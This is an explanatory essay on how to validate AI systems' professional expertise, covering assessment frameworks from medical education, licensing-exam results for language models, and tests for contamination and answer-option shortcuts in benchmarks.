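# How to validate the expertise of AI systems before real-world use

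## What has to be shown before a system counts as an expert

Companies now offer AI systems as sources of professional knowledge in medicine, law, accounting and other fields. Some advise the public directly, and others work alongside licensed professionals. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. Validating such a system's expertise means gathering evidence, before people rely on it, that it can do the professional work its maker offers it for. Many of the methods come from the assessment of human professionals, and most of the evidence so far comes from medicine. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, four lawyers (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) count law among the other fields that struggle to test AI products.

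Calling a system an "expert" combines three claims: that it knows the facts, that it can perform the task when tested, and that it performs the task in actual use. A tax assistant could recite the rule on home-office deductions and apply it correctly to a tidy written case, but still fail a client who doesn't think to mention a second job. Competence is the ability to do a professional task well under working conditions, so reciting the rule is not competence, and handling the tidy case is only partial evidence of it.

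Suppose a company builds a telephone assistant that questions callers who feel ill, then advises them to go to an emergency department, see a doctor, or stay at home. What would the company have to show before letting the assistant advise the public with no nurse on the line?

### Miller's four levels

Medical educators have worked on the human version of this problem for decades. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), the physician George Miller proposed a pyramid of four levels, each of which needs its own methods of assessment. The last column below applies his levels to the telephone assistant.

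| Level | What the candidate demonstrates | Typical tests of a doctor | Counterpart for the telephone assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows | Recall of facts | Multiple-choice and short-answer questions | Questions about the warning signs of a stroke |
| Knows how | Use and interpretation of those facts | Written questions built on a case | A written case with every relevant fact supplied, and a choice of three answers |
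| Shows how | Skill in a simulated setting | Practical examinations with standardised patients, people trained to play the same patient in the same way for every candidate | An actor who telephones with a rehearsed illness |
| Does | Work in ordinary practice | Audits of records, observation at work, patients' outcomes | Review of real calls and of what happened to the callers afterwards |

The claim about facts corresponds to the bottom level, the claim about performing a set task to the middle two, and the claim about actual use to the top. Writers label these levels differently. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) uses "competence" for "knows how", a much weaker sense than doing the job well under working conditions.

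The top level differs from the one below in that the candidate is not being tested, and a realistic setting alone does not ensure this. Norcini points out that observation at work counts as "does" only if it is routine or covert. The same actor with the same rehearsed illness can therefore supply evidence at either level, depending on whether the doctor thinks the visit is an examination or an ordinary appointment.

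Norcini called it "sensible but still unproved" to assume that watching real practice tells an employer more than an examination does. Real practice is also hard to score. A patient's outcome depends on the whole team and on how ill the patient was at the start, doctors see different mixes of patients, and a fair estimate requires a large number of them. The telephone assistant would be hard to score too, because a caller who stays at home and recovers might have recovered after any advice. Workplace assessment was still largely unexplored when Miller drew his pyramid, according to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021), and most of the tools for it came later.

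Researchers have begun to sort tests of AI in a similar way. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning in language models, uses Miller's pyramid as background for its own grading of models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) has two levels instead of Miller's four, separating tests of general capability from tests of a particular clinical application. It treats multiple-choice benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring procedure) as an early signal, and reports a growing view that they are not enough to establish readiness for the clinic. Most existing tests are at the lower levels. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

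### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a test result, so the same test can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for medical educators, treats validity as a hypothesis that evidence can support or count against but never finally prove. On this view, calling a test "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence. A buyer cannot tell from the label whether the evidence was favourable, or which users and settings it covered.

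A test can mislead by leaving out part of its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. If the construct is "giving callers safe advice", a written case that lists all the symptoms doesn't test whether the system can draw them out of a confused caller. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct. An assistant might choose the right advice but lose the mark for answering in the wrong format. Neither fault is visible in the score. Tobey and colleagues quote a complaint from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that many evaluations of AI systems do not even state precisely what they measured.

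Reliability is the consistency of scores when the tester repeats the procedure with other questions of the same kind, on another day, or with another marker. The classical theory of tests expresses it as a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A candidate's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. A reliability of 1 means that all differences between candidates' scores reflect differences in their true scores, and at 0.5, half of the variance is noise. An error that recurs identically every time does not lower reliability. For example, if the answer key for the telephone assistant wrongly lists "stay at home" as the correct advice for a feverish newborn, every marker will apply the same key and the scores will be consistent but wrong.

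A test must be reliable, but reliability alone does not make it valid. *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) argues that reliability sets an upper limit on validity. It also warns that testers tend to report reliability instead of validity because reliability can be calculated with a formula, whereas validity requires human judgement and is harder to defend.

### Kane's chain of inferences

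Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, gave testers a way to organise that judgement by dividing the path from a test to a decision into four inferences. Scoring goes from a performance to a score, generalization from that score to how the candidate would do on similar questions across the whole area the test covers, extrapolation from there to real work, and the last inference from real work to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that can be false. Kane wanted testers to list these assumptions before collecting data, starting with the most doubtful, and then check them against the evidence.

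To score the telephone assistant's conversations, the company has to show that its answer key is right, that its markers understand the scoring sheet, that a second marker would give the same verdict, and that the mark captures what matters in a call. If the sheet records only the final advice, an assistant would pass for telling a caller to "see a doctor" without saying that they needed one within the hour. Accuracy alone can also mislead. McKinney and colleagues give an example from medical notes, in which a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time if 5% of notes document a condition, yet it misses every case. Similarly, if five callers in a hundred need an emergency department, an assistant that never sends anyone there could also score 95%.

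Generalization depends on how many cases the company tried and how it chose them. Cook and Hatala report a recurring finding in the assessment of health professionals: performance on one task does not predict performance on another. Results from two hundred cases of chest pain would be poor evidence of how the system handles feverish children. The company needs to plan its cases to cover a range of complaints, ages and degrees of urgency, with enough of each to support a conclusion. It also needs to run cases more than once, since a language model can produce different answers to identical input.

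The step to real work is the one I would expect a maker to be worst prepared for.

A written case comes with the relevant facts already picked out, while real callers leave things out, contradict themselves, ring on behalf of someone else or hang up halfway. They may also misunderstand the advice or ignore it. Cook and Hatala discuss a comparable example, a test of whether trainee doctors are ready to attempt a supervised lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the spine with a needle) on a real patient. To support extrapolation from the test to real practice, they look for a link between test scores and supervisors' ratings, procedure logs and harm to patients. The telephone company would need equivalents, such as nurses' reviews of recorded calls and hospital records of callers' eventual diagnoses.

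Even if the system performs well on real calls, the company still has to justify its cut score, the lowest score that counts as a pass, by weighing a missed heart attack against a needless trip to hospital. It also has to show that callers end up better off. Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen as a warning. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because the level is often high in men without cancer, the result leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient.

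The argument needed depends on the decision. If a nurse heard every call and the assistant only suggested advice, the company could accept weaker evidence about the assistant alone, but it would also need evidence that nurses catch its mistakes. Similarly, Cook and Hatala judge the evidence for the lumbar puncture checklist reasonable for letting a trainee try the procedure under supervision, but insufficient for certifying a neurologist to work independently.

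### One weak link is enough

Each inference builds on the result of the one before it, so a strong one cannot make up for one that fails. If the answer key is wrong, adding more cases only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. If the written cases do not resemble real calls, perfect agreement between markers does not help. Crooks and colleagues compare the inferences to a chain limited by its weakest link, and add that work on links that are already strong can be wasteful or even harmful.

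A company that wants stable scores could drop every case on which its doctors disagree, put the rest into one format, and supply all the facts up front. Reliability would rise, but the test would no longer include vague and borderline calls, so there would be much less reason to believe that the system would score as well on real phone calls.

*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* gives an example of a partly supported chain. It examines a checklist for preparing a surgical robot and finds support for scoring and for generalization, the latter mainly because independent markers agreed with one another. Extrapolation has partial support, because the test took place on a working robot and scores rose modestly with another measure of skill. The link to a decision is the weakest, since the evidence justifies using the checklist to give trainees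 feedback but not yet to accredit them.

Testers often focus on whatever is easiest to measure. Among 417 studies of simulation-based assessments that Cook and Hatala discuss, 306 compared novices with more experienced people, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. This comparison is weak evidence because experienced people differ from novices in many ways. A supposed test of stitching that actually measured sterile technique would still favour senior surgeons. A chart on which a newer AI model outscores an older one has the same weakness, because the newer model may be better at many things and the chart does not establish which of them the test measured.

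Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework* that Kane's four-step version has limitations. Crooks and colleagues divide the path into eight links. One of the links they add, the administration of the test, matters a great deal for AI. It covers the conditions under which the candidate performs, including whether the candidate had help that would not normally be available.

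### The deployed system is the candidate

A caller always deals with a deployed system, which includes the language model, the company's instructions to it, the tools and data sources it can use, and the safeguards around it. McKinney and colleagues note that the model is often one part of a broader architecture, which may include software that lets it carry out tasks in steps or selects the information it receives. They advise evaluators to know that architecture when they design a test.

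Any of these parts can change the advice. In the telephone assistant, speech recognition might turn "I can't feel my arm" into "I can feel my arm". An instruction to keep calls short might cut off the question that would have revealed a stroke. A fixed rule that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital could make the product safer than the model alone, but could also fill the emergency department with people with strained muscles. A score for the model alone may therefore overstate or understate how well the product performs, and finding out which requires testing the whole product.

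The case for testing the whole product rests more on the logic of validity than on measurements of how much each part matters. Strictly, evidence applies only to the setting and candidates that produced it. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* notes that evidence that an examination can show whether medical students should pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatricians for independent practice. Similarly, testing a model with web search switched on would not justify using it to answer the telephone without web search. The company can also change the model or its instructions after the test. It therefore has to test the version it means to release through calls to its own telephone line, with every instruction, tool and safeguard in place.

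## Professional examinations and what a pass shows

A company that wants evidence of its AI system's expertise can start with existing professional exams. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and financial analysts sit exams that have official answer keys and that thousands of people have taken. AI systems now pass many of these exams, sometimes scoring higher than the best human candidates. How much a pass shows depends on what the exam covers and on what examiners take for granted about the people who sit it.

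### How examiners build a licensing exam

Examiners start with a blueprint, which sets out what the exam will cover and what they can conclude from a score. *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) traces the content to a job analysis, a study of what people in the profession have to be able to do. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the UK, runs a written exam called PLAB 1 for doctors who trained abroad. According to the GMC's *External Examiner Report* (2024), software selects 240 questions to fit a grid of clinical areas and kinds of applied knowledge, such as diagnosis and management. A panel then cuts these to 180 and checks that each has the same right answer in all four UK nations.

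Practising professionals write most of the questions. NBME (2026), the American medical examining body, draws on more than 400 experts and sends each question through rounds of review. It then includes new questions, unscored, in live exams to see whether they are unexpectedly hard or easy and whether they separate candidates who know more from those who know less. The exams test for a minimum standard. The Bar Examiner's *MBE Test Development* describes a reminder to question writers that the US bar exam tests the minimum competence of a newly licensed lawyer, and the GMC's panel is told that its paper is "not to select for excellence".

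No two papers are equally hard, so examiners adjust the scores, a step they call equating. Albanese (2015) explains how this works for the Multistate Bar Examination, the 200-question multiple-choice part of the bar exam in most US states. Each new paper contains a miniature exam of questions from earlier years. Suppose this year's candidates do exactly as well on the old questions as earlier candidates did, but get four percentage points fewer of the new ones right than earlier candidates got on the questions those replaced. The candidates are no weaker, so the new questions must be harder, and the examiners raise the scores to compensate. In practice they use a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's proficiency (θ) and three properties of the question:

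chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. In Albanese's example c is 0.17, so a candidate whose proficiency equals the question's difficulty has about a 0.59 chance of answering correctly.

That leaves the cut score. Most credentialing bodies use some version of the Angoff method, in which judges picture a barely competent candidate and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Take an exam of five questions, for which a judge estimates 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5:

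0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.5

The cut score is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. The same average on a 180-question paper would give a pass mark of 126. With several judges, the examiners average their totals, so a second judge's total of 3.1 would lower the cut score to 3.3. Usually the judges discuss the questions on which they differ most and then revise their estimates. Fabrey and colleagues write that "selecting a standard is a policy decision, not a calculation", and the judges' result is only a recommendation to the body that runs the exam.

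When an exam is open only to people with a particular degree and three years' experience, the judges assume that the barely competent candidate has everything that normally comes with both, beyond what is in the textbook. The cut score is how much knowledge the examiners demand from somebody with that background, and they never had to decide what the same score would mean from a candidate with no background at all.

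### How AI systems now score

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave Japan's national medical examination to four models released in 2025. They used 793 questions, 393 from the 2019 exam and all 400 from the 2025 exam, and entered the text and images into the models' ordinary chat interfaces in August 2025. They started a new chat for each question, except for linked questions, which they kept together. They switched off web search, or in Grok's case told the model not to use it, and marked the answers against the official key.

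| Model | All 793 questions | 590 text-only | 203 with images | 133 that fewer than 70% of students got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Grok-4 | 95.6% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

The differences in overall score between the four models are small enough to be due to chance. All four comfortably passed both years' papers under the official rules. On the larger part of the 2025 exam, where the pass mark was 221 out of 300, the models scored around 290, while a Japanese exam-preparation school put the average student's score at about 230. The exam also includes a few "taboo" answers, and a candidate who picks more than three of them fails regardless of the total, but no model picked any.

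A doctor and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers. In 31 cases a model chose several options when only one was allowed, and the right option was always among them. In 32 cases a model misread an image, and the reviewers noticed that models confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans. In another 15 a model chose the wrong first action in a complicated case. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge questions (95.3% to 96.7%) as on clinical ones (94.9% to 97.8%) when the pooled percentages are calculated from the correct totals of 300 and 493 questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models did better on general knowledge, but they used totals of 293 and 497.

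Most exam studies cover one profession, but Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, assembled 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 Korean licences, including those for physicians, pharmacists, lawyers, patent attorneys and accountants. They applied the official pass rules as far as they could, although some exams rely too heavily on images to reproduce in full. Under most of these rules, a candidate needs at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall. The best of the early-2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, passed 12 of the 14 exams, and the weakest passed none. OpenAI's o1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude (78.1% against 77.7%) but passed only ten exams, because it scored too low in particular subjects. Leading models did well in medicine and badly in law, where the answers depend on Korean statutes.

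In finance, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 mock questions from the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst programme, a qualification for investment professionals. Six models passed all three levels. The third level includes questions that candidates answer in writing, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on those. However, the institute that runs the exam does not publish its pass mark, so researchers use an estimate (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, 2025). For the upper two levels, the estimate is 60% overall and 50% in each topic, and a score above 90% would exceed almost any plausible pass mark. There is less recent evidence for accounting, and the most useful comes from the accountants' papers in the Korean suite.

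Results in law are more mixed and seem to depend heavily on the exam's format. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) trained a model that beat the official pass mark, under the original scoring rules, on questions that require candidates to judge several propositions together. Japanese candidates also have to write long answers about complicated sets of facts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), members of a law faculty graded 189 such answers from three models. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, barely above 25, the score below which a real candidate fails outright. Of the 441 references to court precedents, 295 were false. The newest of the three models dates from April 2025, so the study is poor evidence about current systems, but it does show that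 a multiple-choice score would have been a poor guide to those three models' abilities.

Three Thai examiners recreated exam conditions more closely in early 2026. They wrote new essay questions, then graded answers from 42 law students and eight models without knowing that any AI system had taken part. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models averaged 13.12 out of 30, within the range of the students' scores but below the conventional pass mark of 15. The models included leading commercial ones as well as ones that anyone can download, so the average understates how well the best models did.

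Three questions is a small sample, and fresh exam material is generally scarce. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a small open model for Japanese law, reports wide confidence intervals because its developers had only three clean exam papers for testing the model.

### GPT-4 and the top ten per cent

Unlike a pass mark, a percentile depends on which test takers are in the comparison. GPT-4's well-known bar exam result is an example. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, a US bar exam that is half multiple choice and half written work, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its score was 298 out of 400.

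The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it matched a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have failed it before. Albanese puts repeat candidates at about 60% in February and under 20% in July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would have stood among other groups:

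| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6. About 62% of them would then score below GPT-4's 298, and about 31% would miss 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 31% who would pass but score below GPT-4, or 45% of the 69% who would pass. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile. The researchers who ran the original test reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

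Martínez accepted the multiple-choice score, which his own runs nearly matched (75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original test). He was more worried about the written part, because the graders had no official rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and initially knew which answers were GPT-4's. He also found that GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a carefully written prompt. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

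GPT-4 is long obsolete, but researchers still compare newer models with human test-takers. Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* that three models scored 92.5% to 96% on a German medical test on which the average student gets about 35%. Students take this test throughout their studies to track their progress, but its questions are at graduate level, so many test-takers have not yet learned the material. The models' scores are high, but a hospital can learn very little from a 60-point lead over a group that includes beginners. Anyone who proposes that a licensed AI system must match the median human would first have to specify the comparison group.

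### From a pass to a claim of competence

The usual argument from exams to competence is that a system is as competent as professionals because it passed the exam they pass. This conclusion depends on further assumptions that are usually left unstated.

1. The system passed the exam.
2. People who pass the exam are competent to practise.
3. In people, the skills that the exam does not test tend to accompany the skills it does test, and the same is true of the system.
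4. Therefore the system is as competent as the people who pass.

The first premise is true of many models and exams, provided that "the exam" means the whole exam. A model that has passed only the multiple-choice part of a bar exam has not passed the full exam that lawyers take.

For people, exam results are a rough guide to competence in practice. Doctors who had passed PLAB, the UK's licensing exam for overseas graduates, did worse than UK graduates in later specialist exams, though both groups were allowed to practise. MDDUS's *Raise pass marks for overseas graduates* reports that researchers recommended raising the pass mark of the written paper by about 27 marks. But John Norcini and colleagues reported in 2014 that among foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania, those with higher scores on a US licensing exam had lower death rates among the patients they treated for heart attacks and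 heart failure. This doesn't prove that the tested knowledge saved anyone, since doctors who score well may also be more careful or work in better hospitals. For licensing, it is enough that higher scores go along with whatever protects patients.

The third premise usually goes unstated. It is reasonable for human candidates because other people check much of what a written exam leaves out. Candidates for the Japanese medical exam have completed six years of training, during which teachers could see whether they listened to patients and admitted mistakes. Foreign-trained doctors in the UK also take a practical exam after the written one. A language model has no such record. It may have been trained on far more medical text than any student has read without ever having examined a patient or been corrected by a supervisor on a ward.

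Examiners also have little reason to test abilities that all their human candidates share, because they want questions that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Telling left from right on an X-ray is probably one such ability. An examiner would be astonished if a student scored 96% and still mixed up the sides, but the models in the Japanese study did roughly that, and it was noticed only because two people read through the errors.

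Other evidence also suggests that strength in one skill is a less reliable sign of strength in another for models than for people. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human candidates on Indian law exams. On three sets of multiple-choice papers, the model beat the top human scores by an average of 14 to 25 points. On three written papers, five graders separately marked the model's answers and a human's, and all five gave the human the higher total, by 9 to 50 points. The bar exam table above shows the same gap for GPT-4, which was at the 69th percentile for multiple choice and the 15th for writing when compared with candidates who passed.

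Gaps like these may close. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on written finance questions, well above any of the older models' results in law, though the comparison is loose because the subjects differ. I suspect writing will soon stop being the weak point on exams of this kind. That would remove one known exception to the third premise, but it wouldn't establish the premise. Somebody would still have to test the skills the exam omits, such as drawing the facts out of a confused caller.

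A study like Norcini's could support the premise. Researchers would use AI systems with different exam scores to care for similar patients, then check whether the higher-scoring systems led to better outcomes. No such study appears to exist for AI. It would also be difficult to run with the leading models, because their scores on medical exams are now so close. Four systems scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, which leaves almost no variation to compare with outcomes, and an exam designed to test for a minimum standard was not meant to rank candidates who score that high.

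### What exams are good for

Exams still deserve a place in validation, mainly because they are cheap. Hong and colleagues spent about $4,000 to run all their commercial models on more than 5,000 questions from licensing and technical exams, a small fraction of the cost of a clinical trial. The questions already exist, and specialists have reviewed them. New exam papers come out at least once a year, which helps researchers avoid testing models on questions from their training data. PLAB 1 typically has a reliability above 0.9, which is higher than most purpose-built AI tests would probably reach.

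Exams also let buyers compare systems, because every model can answer the same questions under the same rule, and buyers can see how human candidates did on them. This works best with the official pass rules, which are often stricter than an average score. In the Korean results, ranking by accuracy alone would have put o1 ahead of Claude and misled a client who needed help in one of o1's weak subjects.

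Exams are most useful for ruling out unqualified systems. A system that doesn't know the warning signs of a stroke should not answer calls from people who may be having one, and a written exam can reveal that gap without a simulated call. Ruling a system out doesn't require the third premise, only that the job depends on the tested knowledge, which the job analysis behind the exam blueprint is meant to establish. A tester should still read the wrong answers before rejecting a system, because some errors come from the exam's format. In the Japanese study, 31 errors came from selecting too many options.

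Exams rule out more models in some fields than in others. The leading models all pass general medicine exams, so these exams do little to narrow the choice among them. Exams can still rule out small models that a company runs on its own computers to save money, and general-purpose models sold for work under a country's laws that they handle poorly. In the Korean suite, Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, passed only three of the 14 exams.

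## Whether a high score reflects knowledge

A model can score high on a test without having the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The four models that Liu and colleagues tested scored above 95% on Japan's medical exam. The obvious explanation is that they know medicine, but three others are possible. First, the models' training data may contain test questions or answers, which is called contamination and lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Second, the question format may offer a shortcut by giving the answer away, for example through wrong options that nobody would choose. Third, the test may measure the wrong skill, so that a model can do what the questions ask but the job needs something else.

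A tester can tell these explanations apart by changing the test and seeing what happens to the score.

| Rival explanation | What the tester changes | What would support the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Uses questions written after the model's training, or never published | The score falls, although people find the new questions no harder |
| Shortcuts | Alters the options, or removes information the answer should depend on | The score falls when the options change, or stays high when the information is missing |
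| Wrong skill | Compares the score with other tests and with real work | Models that score higher do the job no better |

### Contamination

Exam questions circulate widely online, and developers train models on large amounts of web text, so the questions can contaminate the training data without anybody cheating. Bean and colleagues describe a less direct route, in which developers who spend years trying to improve on the same benchmark keep the techniques that happen to suit it. The effect is similar to training on the questions.

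The cleanest check is to use questions written after the model's training data was collected. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, on which scores dropped significantly when researchers tried a new set of similar questions. They think contamination is the likely cause. But the new questions may also be harder. Bar examiners deal with this by repeating some old questions in each new paper, which doesn't work for an AI model because it may have seen the old questions. The tester instead needs to know how people did on both sets to compare their difficulty.

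Private question sets avoid the wait for new exams. The organisers of MedMCQA, a benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, keep the official test answers private and score submissions on their own leaderboard. But outsiders cannot check a hidden answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran twelve models on 3,076 public medical questions and found 107 that every model got wrong according to the key. On 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer. The researchers then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 keys, and it judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No doctor has checked those verdicts, but a buyer should give little weight to a one-point lead on such a test.

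A tester who has only public questions can still look for signs that the model has memorized them. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used a quiz in which a model must pick out a question's original wording from reworded copies. On Polish medical and dental exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026, they found limited contamination that was no lower for the 2026 exams. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was 17.5% to 18% for 2015 and 13.5% to 18% for 2026. Meta released that model in 2024, so it cannot have trained on a 2026 exam. Unless the examiners reused old questions, the quiz seems to produce contamination estimates of roughly that size even where there is none.

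Nananukul and Kejriwal used a different probe. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote a question close enough to the original to count as a match 26.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the question, because a well-informed reader can infer a question from a distinctive set of options. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. Excluding every reconstructed question would therefore lower their overall average of 82.3% by about 1.3 percentage points. The probe can miss questions that a model has seen but cannot reproduce. Even so, memorised questions do not appear to be the main reason these models score well.

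### Replacing the right answer

A model that works out the answer to a question should be able to detect when that answer is missing from the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, starting with 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these in March and April 2025, with instructions to reason step by step.

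| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, altered | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text assigns the three middle falls differently, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The printed confidence intervals also appear to be based on 74 questions, not 68. Neither problem changes the broad result that every model did worse and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

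Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. That holds only for a test-taker who settles on an answer before looking at the options, and people often don't. In the paper's example, the right answer is "Reassurance", which a student who half remembers the material would probably pick on sight. With that option gone, the student has to be confident that every remaining test or treatment is wrong, and might settle for one that looks harmless. Anyone would need firmer knowledge to answer the altered question, especially when it asks for the "best" next step, since the second-best step may be quite defensible.

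So some of the drop in scores probably isn't specific to AI. How much is unknown, because no people took the test. If medical students also lost ten points on the same 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop would be unremarkable, but Llama's would still be alarming.

Another weakness of the design is that a model could score 100% on the altered questions by always choosing "None of the other answers". Lasik and colleagues found a version of this problem when they made the same kind of change to thousands of Polish exam questions. The change raised the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish medical finals, but lowered it from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English versions. Lasik and colleagues attribute the Polish result to a habit of choosing the new option. A tester can catch this habit by also adding the option to questions where it is wrong.

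The other models that Lasik and colleagues tested did much worse after the change. The study used 21 models that anyone can download and left out the flagship commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 88.3% to 52.8% on the altered questions from the Polish medical finals. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English versions, far more than it did on Bedi and colleagues' questions. The drop was probably larger because the Polish study made models answer with only a letter where possible, without writing out their reasoning, and because software rather than a clinician selected the questions to alter.

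*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) provides some evidence on a stronger model from outside medicine. It is a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, built from 120 rules that link sensor readings to repairs. *DiagnosticIQ* reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as the only valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old repair 63% of the time and the correct option 21%. Two other models also mostly kept the old answer. This result is harder to explain away than the medical ones because the old answer no longer followed from the changed question, but there is no human score to compare it with.

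### Removing what the answer depends on

Another way to test for shortcuts is to remove information that a question is supposed to require. If a question requires an X-ray, a model that cannot see the X-ray should do no better than chance. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on questions from two medical journals that pair a short case with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions. On the *JAMA* questions it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so many of them can evidently be answered without the images.

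The more telling test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options, and separately replaced the wrong ones with irrelevant options from other questions. DeepSeek-VL2 is missing from the table because its output in this part was meaningless.

| Accuracy on the 175 questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
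| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image shown | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Image shown, options reordered | 70.9% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| Image shown, all wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| No image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
| No image, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 0.6% |
| No image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

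Four of the five models scored above chance without seeing the image. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored almost zero because it usually declined to answer. A patient would want a doctor who had not seen the scan to do the same, but declining would lower its score on an ordinary exam.

In the last row, accuracy fell to chance even though the correct answer was still among the options. A model that simply remembered the answer should have found it. The models' shortcut seems to have been to use the wrong options, either because they recognized the whole set from training or because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. Doctors might be able to guess in some of the same ways, but Gu and colleagues did not test any.

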